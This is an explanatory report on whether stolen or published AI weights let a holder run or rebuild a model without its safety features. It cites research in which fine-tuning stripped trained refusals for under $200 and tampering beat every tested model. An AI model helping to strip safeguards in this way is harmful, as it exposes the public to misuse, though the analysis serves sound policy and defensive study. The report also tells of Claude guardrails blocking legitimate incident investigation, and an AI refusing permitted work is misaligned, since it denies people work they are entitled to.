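# Does holding an advanced AI system let you build an equivalent one without its safety features?

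## What an AI system is made of, and what it means to rebuild one

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model, the software and chips that run it, and the controls its developer adds. Some of those controls exist to prevent harm, for instance by stopping the system from helping with a weapon or by restricting it to certain hardware. Other people can get the system through theft, the capture of a device, or the developer's decision to publish it, and they may want its abilities without its restrictions. Whether having the system gives them a practical way to achieve that depends on which parts they have and exactly what they want to build.

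### The parts of a system

The core of the model is its weights, also called parameters, which are a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Kimi K3, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download, run and alter its weights. It has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026).

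The architecture is the plan for how the model's weights combine to turn an input into an output. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights. The model picks 16 experts for each token (a word or a piece of one), so each step uses about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights. A plan like this fits in a short table, and developers openly borrow from one another's plans. Three models in the family that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes take their depth, width and attention layout from Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

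A weights file does nothing without code to load it and carry out the calculations. Writing that code for K3 took substantial work. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, describes a redesigned memory cache, new low-level routines for the chips, and a program that turns a conversation into the exact sequence of tokens the model requires. Mistakes in this code make the model's output worse. Moonshot AI warns, for example, that K3's output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

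Developers produce the weights using training data and a training recipe, which is the full set of choices about data mixture, order of stages, settings and training tasks. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by an outsider, outlines one such recipe. During pretraining, the long first stage on very large amounts of data, Moonshot increased the length of text the model could handle from about 8,000 tokens to a million in four steps. After a round of supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), it trained nine specialist versions by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and then trained a single model on the output of all nine. Such an outline doesn't include the data. NVIDIA's page for K3 (2026) lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed, and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says that Moonshot published its method for collecting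 the datasets but not the datasets themselves.

Developers who sell access to a model also run filters and tools around it. Outsiders seldom see the filters, but their effects show up in test results. Moonshot AI ran 80 programming tasks on several models, and ten of the tasks triggered what it calls the "cyber guard" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and 13 others triggered a "fallback", a switch away from the requested model.

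The remaining parts are the chips and the people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights, which a developer can isolate on secured servers, with algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Insights are much harder to isolate because they are spread across code on many hard drives, documents, chat messages and the heads of researchers and executives. Some of this know-how is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain from practice and that documents do not fully convey.

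### What each kind of access gives

| Access | What the holder gets | What the holder lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use of a service | Answers to whatever requests the filters let through | Weights, code, data, recipe, any control over the filters |
| A captured device | Chips, plus the weights and software in its storage, perhaps encrypted | Data, recipe, people |
| A weights file | Everything the model has learned, in usable form | Data, recipe, the developer's filters, sometimes the code to run it |
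| Source code | The architecture and the running code, perhaps the training code | Weights, usually the data |
| The whole design | Architecture, code and recipe, perhaps the data | Weights, the computing power to train them, practised staff |

Paying to use a model is cheap. Moonshot AI charges at most $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The buyer gets the model's answers but not the model itself, which stays on someone else's machines.

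How much of a model someone can get from a captured device depends on how its owner set it up. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, describes a setup that spreads K3 over four machines. Each machine's chips hold only a quarter of the model while it runs, but each machine also keeps a complete copy on its disk. Anyone who stole one machine would have all of K3, unless the owner had encrypted the disk. If the machines instead streamed the weights from elsewhere, the thief might get only a fragment.

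Someone can have an AI system's weights without its full design, or the design without the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that people with the weights can fine-tune a model extensively (train it further on a small amount of new data) but cannot reproduce it from scratch without the training code and data. In contrast, a programmer's repository, also titled *Kimi K3*, re-implements the architecture and training methods from Moonshot's published report without the weights. On a laptop, it runs a model of 20 million parameters, 140,000 times smaller than the original's 2.8 trillion. The code can describe the full-size model, but the repository does not cover full-scale training and contains none of K3's trained weights.

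### Where the safety features sit

Developers can put a safety feature in four places, and each travels differently when the system changes hands.

Trained refusals come from post-training, the later and shorter stages that teach a model to follow instructions, to reason and to decline certain requests. The refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights has them too. A holder who can run the model can usually change them by training it further, and Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing so as minimal.

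A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Any copy of the weights then lacks that knowledge too, and removing the model's refusals won't restore it. The holder has to supply it, which may be hard if the knowledge is scarce or takes skill to judge.

Filters are separate programs on the developer's servers that check requests and answers. Copying the weights does not copy the filters, so a thief does not have to remove them.

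Hardware restrictions are built into the device. For example, a chip might run only models with an approved signature, or keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside itself. These restrictions constrain a holder who needs that particular device, but they no longer apply once the weights have been extracted from it.

A paying customer may thus face all four kinds at once, while someone with a plain weights file faces only the trained refusals and the gaps in knowledge. Their strength varies between developers. According to Business Standard, Yaron Singer, who heads the testing firm Frontier Security, told Bloomberg that K3 lacks the internal guardrails that the leading American laboratories build into their models. He was speaking after a test in which K3 looked up the answers online, so this is one firm's judgement after one incident.

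### Three routes to a system without the safety features

The most direct route is to keep the copied weights and train them a little further. The tools for this can be available as soon as the weights are. On the day Moonshot released K3, LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, reported training it further with a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Over a 12-hour run, K3's score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. A model this strong should start much higher on a contest that old, so the test conditions were probably restrictive. The run is therefore better evidence that outsiders could train K3 than that they made it more capable. It did not involve safety features, but a holder who wanted to change those would need the same tools.

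Another route is distillation, which means training one model on a large number of another model's outputs. A paying customer can attempt this without the first model's weights, and Business Standard reports that American officials have accused Moonshot of doing so to build K3. Holding the weights still helps, because the holder can generate as many outputs as their chips allow, without a filter or a company monitoring the account.

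The third route is to build a new system with one's own data, recipe and training run. The captured artefact then provides hints. Source code, design documents or an engineer willing to talk may help more than the weights, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them.

People in this debate often conflate altering a copy of a model with building one independently. "Whoever has the weights has the model" and "nobody can recreate a model from its weights" are both largely true, though they sound contradictory, because the first is about altering and the second about building. A holder who wants only today's abilities without the refusals has no reason to rebuild anything. One who wants a successor, or a line of products that no longer depends on a stolen file, has to know how to make such systems, which can't be learned from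 the file alone.

### How much hardware the weights need

Even the direct route needs chips with enough memory to hold the model. A byte is eight bits, so 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. At 8 bits each, they take up 2.8 terabytes.

K3's format lies between the two, much nearer the lower figure. The model card lists it as "MXFP4 weights / MXFP8 activations". Activations are intermediate results that the model discards as it runs, so the 8 does not describe the stored file. MXFP4 uses 4 bits for each weight, plus a scaling factor shared by a block of weights. NVIDIA (2026), on the page for its converted version of K3, states that the original stores only its experts in this format and keeps its attention layers at 16 bits. Hyperstack measured the download at 1,560.94 gigabytes, and the developer and blogger Simon Willison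 gives the same size, 1.56 terabytes, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is about 4.5 bits per weight.

Dividing the memory a model needs by the memory of one chip gives a lower bound on the number of chips required. Two widely used NVIDIA chips are the H200, which has 141 gigabytes according to vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), and the older H100, which has about 80.

| Format | Size of the weights | H200 chips, weights alone | H100 chips, weights alone |
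|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits throughout | 1.40 TB | 10 | 18 |
| K3 as released | 1.56 TB | 12 | 20 |
| 8 bits throughout | 2.80 TB | 20 | 35 |

Real installations need more chips, because the model also needs working memory and its parts must divide evenly among the chips. vLLM recommends 16 H200s for the released version. Hyperstack needed 32 H100s, because 16 could not hold the weights and the next number that divides both the model's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168 is 32. vLLM found that one machine with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300s is enough, though the model barely fits. An 8-bit version would therefore take at least two such machines, or 16 chips.

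These are the minimum numbers for running the model. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators to serve many users efficiently, but a holder who wants the system for private use doesn't need that many.

Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 chips, a discounted rate that lets the provider take them back at any time. At that rate, a weekend costs about $3,100 and a month about $46,000. The model went live eleven minutes after the software started, using commands that the company has since published. Hyperstack sells this service, so it has an incentive to make it look easy, but the log of the run matches its timings.

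### Equivalent, practical, and what possession is worth

An equivalent system is one that does the same tasks about as well as the original, however its makers built it. This definition has to allow for small differences. When NVIDIA compared its converted K3 with the original on six tests, the scores differed by less than one percentage point on each, some up and some down, which is too little to make it a different system. Separately built models can be close on one measure and further apart on another, so equivalence depends on the task the holder cares about. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* cites an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on which K3 nearly equals its rivals, scoring 57.1 to Claude Fable 5's 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 58.9. But on CritPt, a reasoning test in Moonshot AI's own table, K3 scores 23.4, compared with 28.6 for Claude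 Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot concedes a noticeable gap in user experience.

Safety features complicate the comparison further because they can lower a system's score, so a rebuilt system without them can outscore an original of the same ability. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on a test of long programming jobs, but Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

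Whether a route is practical depends on the holder's money, time and skill. An individual might have thousands of dollars, some months and whatever skill one person can acquire. A company can spend millions and hire a specialist team. A state can spend billions over several years, and can recruit or compel people with the right experience. All of them could rent chips to run K3 for a weekend, but the individual and most companies could not train a model of its size from scratch.

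What possession is worth can then be put as a subtraction:

value of possession = cost of reaching an equivalent without the artefact − cost of reaching it with the artefact

Here "equivalent" means a system with the same ability but without the safety features. Building one takes money, time and skill, which are counted separately because money does not always buy the other two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would need $300 million and 18 months to train such a system on its own, but only $1 million and one month if it had the original's weights. The weights would save it $299 million and 17 months. If it would need $250 million and 15 months with the source code alone, the code would save it $50 million and three months. The company would need electricity and chips to run the finished system either way, so these largely cancel out, though they still affect whether a route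 is practical.

A stolen model is useful only to the extent that it is better than what is freely available. If an open-weight model with few safeguards is already as capable, anyone can start from that, and stealing the closed model saves almost nothing. Matching a stolen model without having it also gets cheaper over time. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" finds that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate held, the computing cost of matching a stolen model would fall to an eighth in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

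An individual may be unable to train an advanced model from scratch, since no one person could raise enough money for the training run. If so, having the weights makes an otherwise impossible project possible. A state with capable laboratories could train a comparable model anyway, so stealing the weights would save it money and perhaps a year or so. The know-how behind the weights might be worth more to it, because that lowers the cost of every later model as well.

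## Four answers to the question

People who write about AI theft disagree about how much a copy of an AI system helps its holder. Some think a copy of the weights is all a thief needs. Others reply that the holder can use that system but learns little from it about building the next one. A third group thinks theft changes little because similar systems soon become public whatever a developer does. Researchers who work on safeguards think it depends on whether the developer puts the safety features where a copier will struggle to remove them.

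Few of these writers set out to answer exactly this question. Most asked what a developer should protect or what a government should allow, so applying their arguments here takes some care.

### Possession is enough

This argument starts from the cost of producing a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, describes weights as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Lead author Sella Nevo, who directed a research centre at RAND, explained the reasoning to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer needs a great deal of computing power, an enormous amount of data, and algorithms that researchers have spent years improving. The weights are the result of all this, so a thief who copies them gets the same file without paying to produce it.

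Nevo cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting salaries and infrastructure. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At half a cent, $78 million would pay for 15.6 trillion tokens of output. Running a model can cost more today. Moonshot AI charges three times Nevo's upper figure for K3's output, though that price presumably includes a profit. Even so, training a model costs so much more than running one that the argument still holds.

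Nevo conceded that a thief would also need the exact architecture, which the file may not reveal, and someone who knows enough machine learning to get the model working. He called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

In his account, the thief can then easily make a copy without safety features, because the company can't monitor the stolen system and fine-tuning can remove its trained refusals.

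Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, makes the same argument. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry who are working out how AI companies could withstand the most capable state attackers. A developer whose weights are stolen loses very expensive intellectual property, but Thiergart thinks it matters much more that the thief can remove the safety training and that nobody then controls who uses the model or for what.

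American politicians have taken up this view. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, Alper describes letters that Ro Khanna sent at the end of September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He wrote that if China stole the weights of an advanced model, it could wipe out the American lead with a single click, and that if a hostile non-state group stole them, it could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) had already announced in April nine letters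 to AI companies, with questions that included whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models.

Khanna's claim about China goes further than Nevo's. A stolen copy could bring a thief level with the developer on the day of the theft. To stay level, the thief would have to know how to train the next model, or steal that one too. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once better ones appear. Nevo accepted that this matters in a contest between countries, but he thought the theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He thought it hardly mattered for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

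Little direct evidence exists to test any of this because, as Alper notes, few thefts of weights are publicly known. The closest substitute is evidence from open-weight models, whose users already have the weights a thief would have. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that users can bypass such models' safeguards, which makes the safeguards "effectively meaningless". The comparison slightly overstates what a thief could do, because a company that publishes a model usually also publishes instructions and working code, whereas a thief may get only the file.

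### Possession gives use, not the ability to build

RAND returned to the subject in July 2026, this time to study know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that a thief can immediately run, fine-tune and profit from a stolen weights file without doing any research. But they say an algorithmic insight offers a "generative advantage", because someone who learns a better training method can use it on many models and adapt it to whatever chips they have. They therefore consider some insights more valuable than any single model.

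Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Suppose an adversary had learned the core of this technique before researchers described it publicly in 2017. The adversary would not have gained a model, but could have made every language model it trained afterward much easier to use and better behaved. The benefit would have grown with each new generation.

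The gap between having a model and knowing how to make one widens over time. Halving the computing power needed every eight months amounts to roughly a threefold gain each year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind leading models also grows about fivefold a year. Together these give a 15-fold annual increase in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for how well developers use it. If both trends held, the leading models would have about 15 times as much effective compute one year after a theft, and 225 times as much after two. Ability grows far more slowly than effective compute, so the newer model would not be 225 times better. But someone who has only the file falls further behind each year, apart from what they can add by training it further, while someone who has learned the methods can try to keep up.

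Following takes resources, however. A stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, although the thief could sell it to somebody who has them. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek rivalled leading American ones on several tests in early 2025 after using roughly a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have estimated that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. Good algorithms saved DeepSeek a lot of computing power, but it still needed a large stock of chips and a skilled staff to find and use those algorithms.

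Many techniques for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software, cost little and are fairly simple to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these techniques could let small teams, or even individuals, increase the capabilities of publicly available models without training one from scratch. Someone who couldn't use a stolen pretraining recipe could therefore still use a stolen technique to improve an open-weight model.

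Banerjee says in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights give away the architecture "but not much else" of the developer's know-how. He allows for two exceptions. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, a thief could question the model about them, and if the model keeps learning while in use, it might pick up secrets that way. He also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already taken many of the company's algorithmic secrets. If so, a real thief may seldom have only the weights. Banerjee describes his post as hastily written and offers no measurements, so it is more useful as a statement of the position than as evidence for it.

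He also doubts that a thief could make much money from the file. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to sell access more cheaply than OpenAI does. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but it would get little research insight and might find a free model nearly as good.

This is all consistent with Nevo on misuse. Banerjee lists removing the guardrails among the reasons to steal weights, and mentions mass surveillance and weapons development as possible uses. Thiergart treats algorithmic secrets as a separate target that is much harder to protect, since a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. Both sides of this apparent dispute accept that weights and know-how are different, and they disagree mainly about which loss to worry about.

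### Possession changes little

Both arguments so far assume that a stolen system is better than anything the thief could get without stealing. Banerjee doubts that this advantage matters much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the best closed ones. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the lag at a few months but warned against trusting the tests behind such figures too much.

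Some people think that AI companies cannot protect their systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. The fullest account of this view is in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who disagrees with it but calls it reasonable.

He presents their reasoning roughly as follows. No company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a secret protects only a few months' lead. Attackers need to succeed only once, and some have huge budgets. The Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. A company that lets fewer employees work with the weights or discuss the algorithms has fewer people to solve its research problems. It cannot insist on government security clearances, because many of its key staff are not American citizens.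 It could not adopt security measures that slowed its research by half or drove its researchers to a rival. Even if it kept the weights safe, rivals could train on its model's answers or hire its staff.

Protecting weights means restricting access, as an example from Nevo's interview shows. If a company gives 50 employees full access and is 98% sure that each one won't leak the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming their decisions are independent. Protecting know-how from the most capable states would be even more disruptive. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, it could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

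Many technology companies make a related case for publishing weights. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed Silicon Valley, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July and had 25 signatories when NVIDIA's chief executive shared it that day (Lichtenberg, 2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

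The signatories argue that keeping a model's weights closed does not make it safe. Attackers can breach closed models, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If society relies on only a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. An incident from the same month supports this last point. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company's staff tried to investigate with closed models. CBS News reports that the guardrails on Anthropic's Claude models misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A holder may therefore have good reasons to want a system without some of its safety features.

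The letter also defends distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique, though the signatories distinguish it from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called this support the only surprising part of the letter. The support fits the wider argument, since distillation is one way to build similar systems without stealing a file.

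The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that a ban would be the wrong response. Many also have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He accepted much of the letter but doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccination campaign takes years even if all goes well.

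He also disputed how close copies get, arguing that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but cannot make them equal or better. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took a similar view in a joint report that November, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, equivalents appear because the originals are available to learn from, not "anyway", and the lag might grow if American companies found a way to stop distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from a crackdown on distillation, so its account needs independent support, but the committee was itself arguing for policies that would favour American models.

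Brundage replies instead that he expects some weights always to be worth protecting, however good the free models become, either because they cost billions to produce or because the developer trained them on sensitive data. He accepts that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can carry them in their heads and pass them on in a sentence. Weights are easier to guard because the files are very large and hardly anyone, even inside the company, needs direct access to them. He wrote this soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, in early 2025, and expected American companies to move further ahead if controls on chip exports held. K3's results in 2026, which were close to those of its closed rivals on some tests, make the argument he was answering look stronger than it did then.

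This answer is weakest for models that a developer has not yet released. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing one, since the thief may get abilities that the public cannot use. For a released model, the gain to someone planning harm depends on how long it takes before a free model can help with the same thing. Nevo is right that a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones appear, but a stolen copy adds very little to the risk once anyone can download an equally dangerous model.

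### It depends on where the developer put the safety

Casper, who works on AI safeguards at MIT, agrees with much of the view that possession is enough. He says anyone who holds an open-weight model can trivially disable the safeguards around it and can undo those inside it "with enough work". He studies how much work that takes and whether developers can increase it.

Casper considers it most promising to remove dangerous material, such as information about biological hazards, from the training data, so that someone who copies the model has no dangerous knowledge to unlock. He reports that in one project this resisted tampering about ten times better than earlier methods, which added protection after pretraining. He calls the result a proof of concept. Filtering very large datasets accurately is hard, and researchers do not fully understand how training data shapes what a model can later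 do.

The method also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out detailed material on pathogens and still sell a good general assistant. Computer security is harder, because fixing a flaw takes much the same skill as exploiting it, and removing that skill would make the system a worse programming tool.

Another option is split deployment, in which the developer publishes some of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its own servers, so users have to send each calculation through the developer. Someone who copies the published layers has only part of the model, and the developer can refuse to run the rest for them. Casper notes that researchers have yet to make such arrangements secure, efficient and competitive with ordinary models. A closed developer could use the same idea to protect against theft by never storing the whole file in one place, unlike Hyperstack,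 which stored all of K3 together.

Developers can also rely on hardware. Brundage imagines data centres that weights cannot leave unless several people agree, with equipment on each cable that lets through only certain kinds of data. The chips would protect the weights even from someone who had the chips in hand. He puts much of his hope in confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. But he wrote that, by all accounts, the versions then available could not handle models as large as those companies sell, and nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers. If such hardware worked, someone who captured a machine could run the model only under its owner's rules and would not have a usable copy of the weights.

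Amodei mentions one further possibility, modular training, in his reply to the open letter. Anthropic and the firm AE Studio have worked on this method, which broadly means training separate parts of a model to hold different kinds of knowledge, so that a developer could leave a dangerous part out of some versions. He calls the research promising, and thinks tests before release should determine whether each open model is safe enough.

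All these methods depend on the developer using them before someone else gets a copy of the model. A thief can choose which company to steal from, and a user can choose which open model to download, so protecting one model well does little to stop someone who would be just as happy with another.

### How far the answers are compatible

Sella Nevo is an author of both RAND reports, and the later one, on know-how, builds on the earlier one, on weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to secure the weights first and then add protection for their insights. They seem to find it consistent to say that stolen weights are dangerous but don't teach a thief how to build a model.

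The value of possessing an AI system is the cost of building an equivalent without it minus the cost of building one with it, and most of the disagreement is about different parts of this subtraction. Nevo compares spending hundreds of millions of dollars without the weights to spending very little with them. Those who emphasise know-how consider the harder goal of continuing to produce new systems, for which the weights save much less. People who think possession changes little expect the cost without the system to fall quickly as free models improve. Casper hopes developers can raise the cost of building an equivalent with the system in hand.

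All four answers could be right about a single theft. Suppose a thief takes a model whose developer trained it to refuse to help with cyberattacks and left most material on pathogens out of its training data. Within weeks, the thief has a copy that helps with cyberattacks, but they still can't train a successor. Four months later, another company publishes a model that is just as good at hacking, so the thief no longer has an advantage over anyone who downloads it. The stolen copy can still give little help with pathogens, unless the thief has found the missing material and trained the copy on it.

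These answers are all correct only because the periods of time in the case are short. Some would have been wrong if the thief had needed three years to remove the refusals, or if no comparable open model had appeared for a decade.

### Six disputed facts

The four answers depend on six questions of fact.

1. How much does it cost to take the safety features off a copy? Nevo and Thiergart treat this as a small matter. Casper agrees about the safety training that developers add late, but thinks that leaving dangerous knowledge out of the data makes the job much harder.

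2. What do the weights reveal about how their developer made them? If Banerjee is right that they show the architecture and little more, a thief who wants to build new models still has most of the work to do.

3. How close can a second system get by training on the first one's answers? Amodei thinks it can come within a few months of the original without drawing level. If it could draw level, paying for access might be nearly as good as stealing the weights.

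4. How quickly can others rebuild a system from a description alone? The argument that possession changes little needs this to be fast and cheap for at least some competitors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to depend on their chips, data and engineers.

5. Does copying the hardware copy the system? Brundage hopes for chips that keep their weights even from someone who has them on a workbench. If engineers can build such chips, a captured device would be worth far less than a plain weights file.

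6. Can a captured system help to build its replacement? Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of a stolen model that makes its new owner's AI research five times faster. With a model like that, the ability to use a system would start to become the ability to build one.

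## What it costs to take the safety features off a copy

The cost of removing safety features is the easiest of the six disputed facts to measure, because researchers can try it on open-weight models. Filters cost nothing to remove, and removing trained refusals has cost less than $200. The cost of restoring knowledge that a developer left out of training is much less clear, and the best hope of protecting a copied model depends on that cost being high.

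### Filters stay behind

The developer's filters stay on its own servers, so a copy of the weights runs unfiltered. Some developers publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but the person running the model decides whether to run the filter too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable.

The developer also loses the other controls of a hosted service. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor how they use that copy, limit or cut off their access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged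 self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, because the copies were on other people's machines.

Casper and colleagues note that leading closed developers often combine safety training with filters and enforcement of their usage policies. Only the safety training comes with the weights, so a thief benefits most when the developer relied heavily on filters.

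### Why refusals are easy to remove

During pretraining, a model processes trillions of tokens and acquires most of its knowledge, including whatever the text contained about pathogens or software flaws. The developer later trains it to refuse certain requests, using far less data. This changes how the model responds to those requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds only a minimal "wrapper" over abilities the model already has.

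Someone who has the weights can train the model further. It already knows biology and programming and understands the requests it refuses, so they only need to change how it responds, which takes little training. This later training can undo the refusals even if the developer spent months on them.

### The price in 2023

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) gives an early figure for this cost. The largest model in Meta's Llama 2-Chat family, with 70 billion weights, was the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. Lermen and colleagues undid that training with LoRA, an efficient kind of fine-tuning. They used a single chip and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples.

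The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%, and the retrained version refused five, or 0.6%. The retrained version also complied with most of a further 103 requests about copyright, a subject the retraining had not covered. Its general abilities did not suffer, with scores rising from 62% to 63% on a broad test of knowledge and from 82% to 83% on a test of common sense.

Lermen and colleagues mainly counted refusals, which does not measure whether the answers would help someone cause harm. They accepted that the models of the time posed limited risks but warned about later models. They kept the retrained model, their data and their exact method private.

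Larger models cost more to retrain. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the largest Llama 2-Chat, and Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for the 32 chips needed just to run it. LMSYS's training run on K3 lasted 12 hours, which would cost $768 at that rate. Training takes more memory than running the model, so the actual cost would be higher, perhaps several times higher. It would probably still be in the thousands of dollars, which some individuals and almost any company could afford.

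Someone who holds a popular open-weight model may not have to remove its safety features themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone who stole a closed model would have to do the fine-tuning themselves, since nobody else would have the file.

### Twenty-one models in 2026

Developers have had three years since Lermen's experiment to make refusals harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured their progress on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, five of which had extra defences against tampering. The tests covered nine kinds of tampering, with 40 variations of each, for a total of about 7,500 attempts across all the models. Some kinds were malicious, and others imitated a business adapting a model for harmless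 purposes.

The researchers tested each tampered model on a set of harmful requests. An automated grader scored every answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A model could score 0.74 by answering about three-quarters of the requests perfectly and refusing the rest, or by giving fairly good answers to all of them. The score doesn't show whether the instructions would work in practice, so a confident but mistaken answer might still score well.

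Hossain and colleagues therefore also required the model to stay capable. They counted an attempt only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that originally scored 45%, for example, could fall no lower than 40.5%. Without this limit, the version of one Qwen model that looked most harmful scored 18% on the test, down from the original model's 59%. A model that damaged may agree to any request, but its answers are unlikely to be much help.

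Even with the limit, all 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Tampering accounted for only part of this, because some models had weak refusals to begin with. Mistral's 7-billion-weight instruction-following model scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 afterwards.

Each worst-case score comes from the most successful of about 360 attempts, but it probably overstates what an ordinary holder could achieve only slightly, because the choice of attack made little difference. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, and the averages across the malicious kinds of tampering from 0.82 to 0.85. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, though much less. It left one 8-billion-weight Llama model with an average score of 0.35, so a company that adapts a model for its own work may make it less safe by accident.

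The 21 models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. In preliminary tests on larger models, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93. The 8-billion-weight Llama scored 0.83 under the same kind of tampering, so the larger Llama's size didn't protect it. K3 is 40 times larger than the 70-billion-weight Llama, and these tests can't rule out that models of that size behave differently.

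### Why developers report stronger defences than outsiders find

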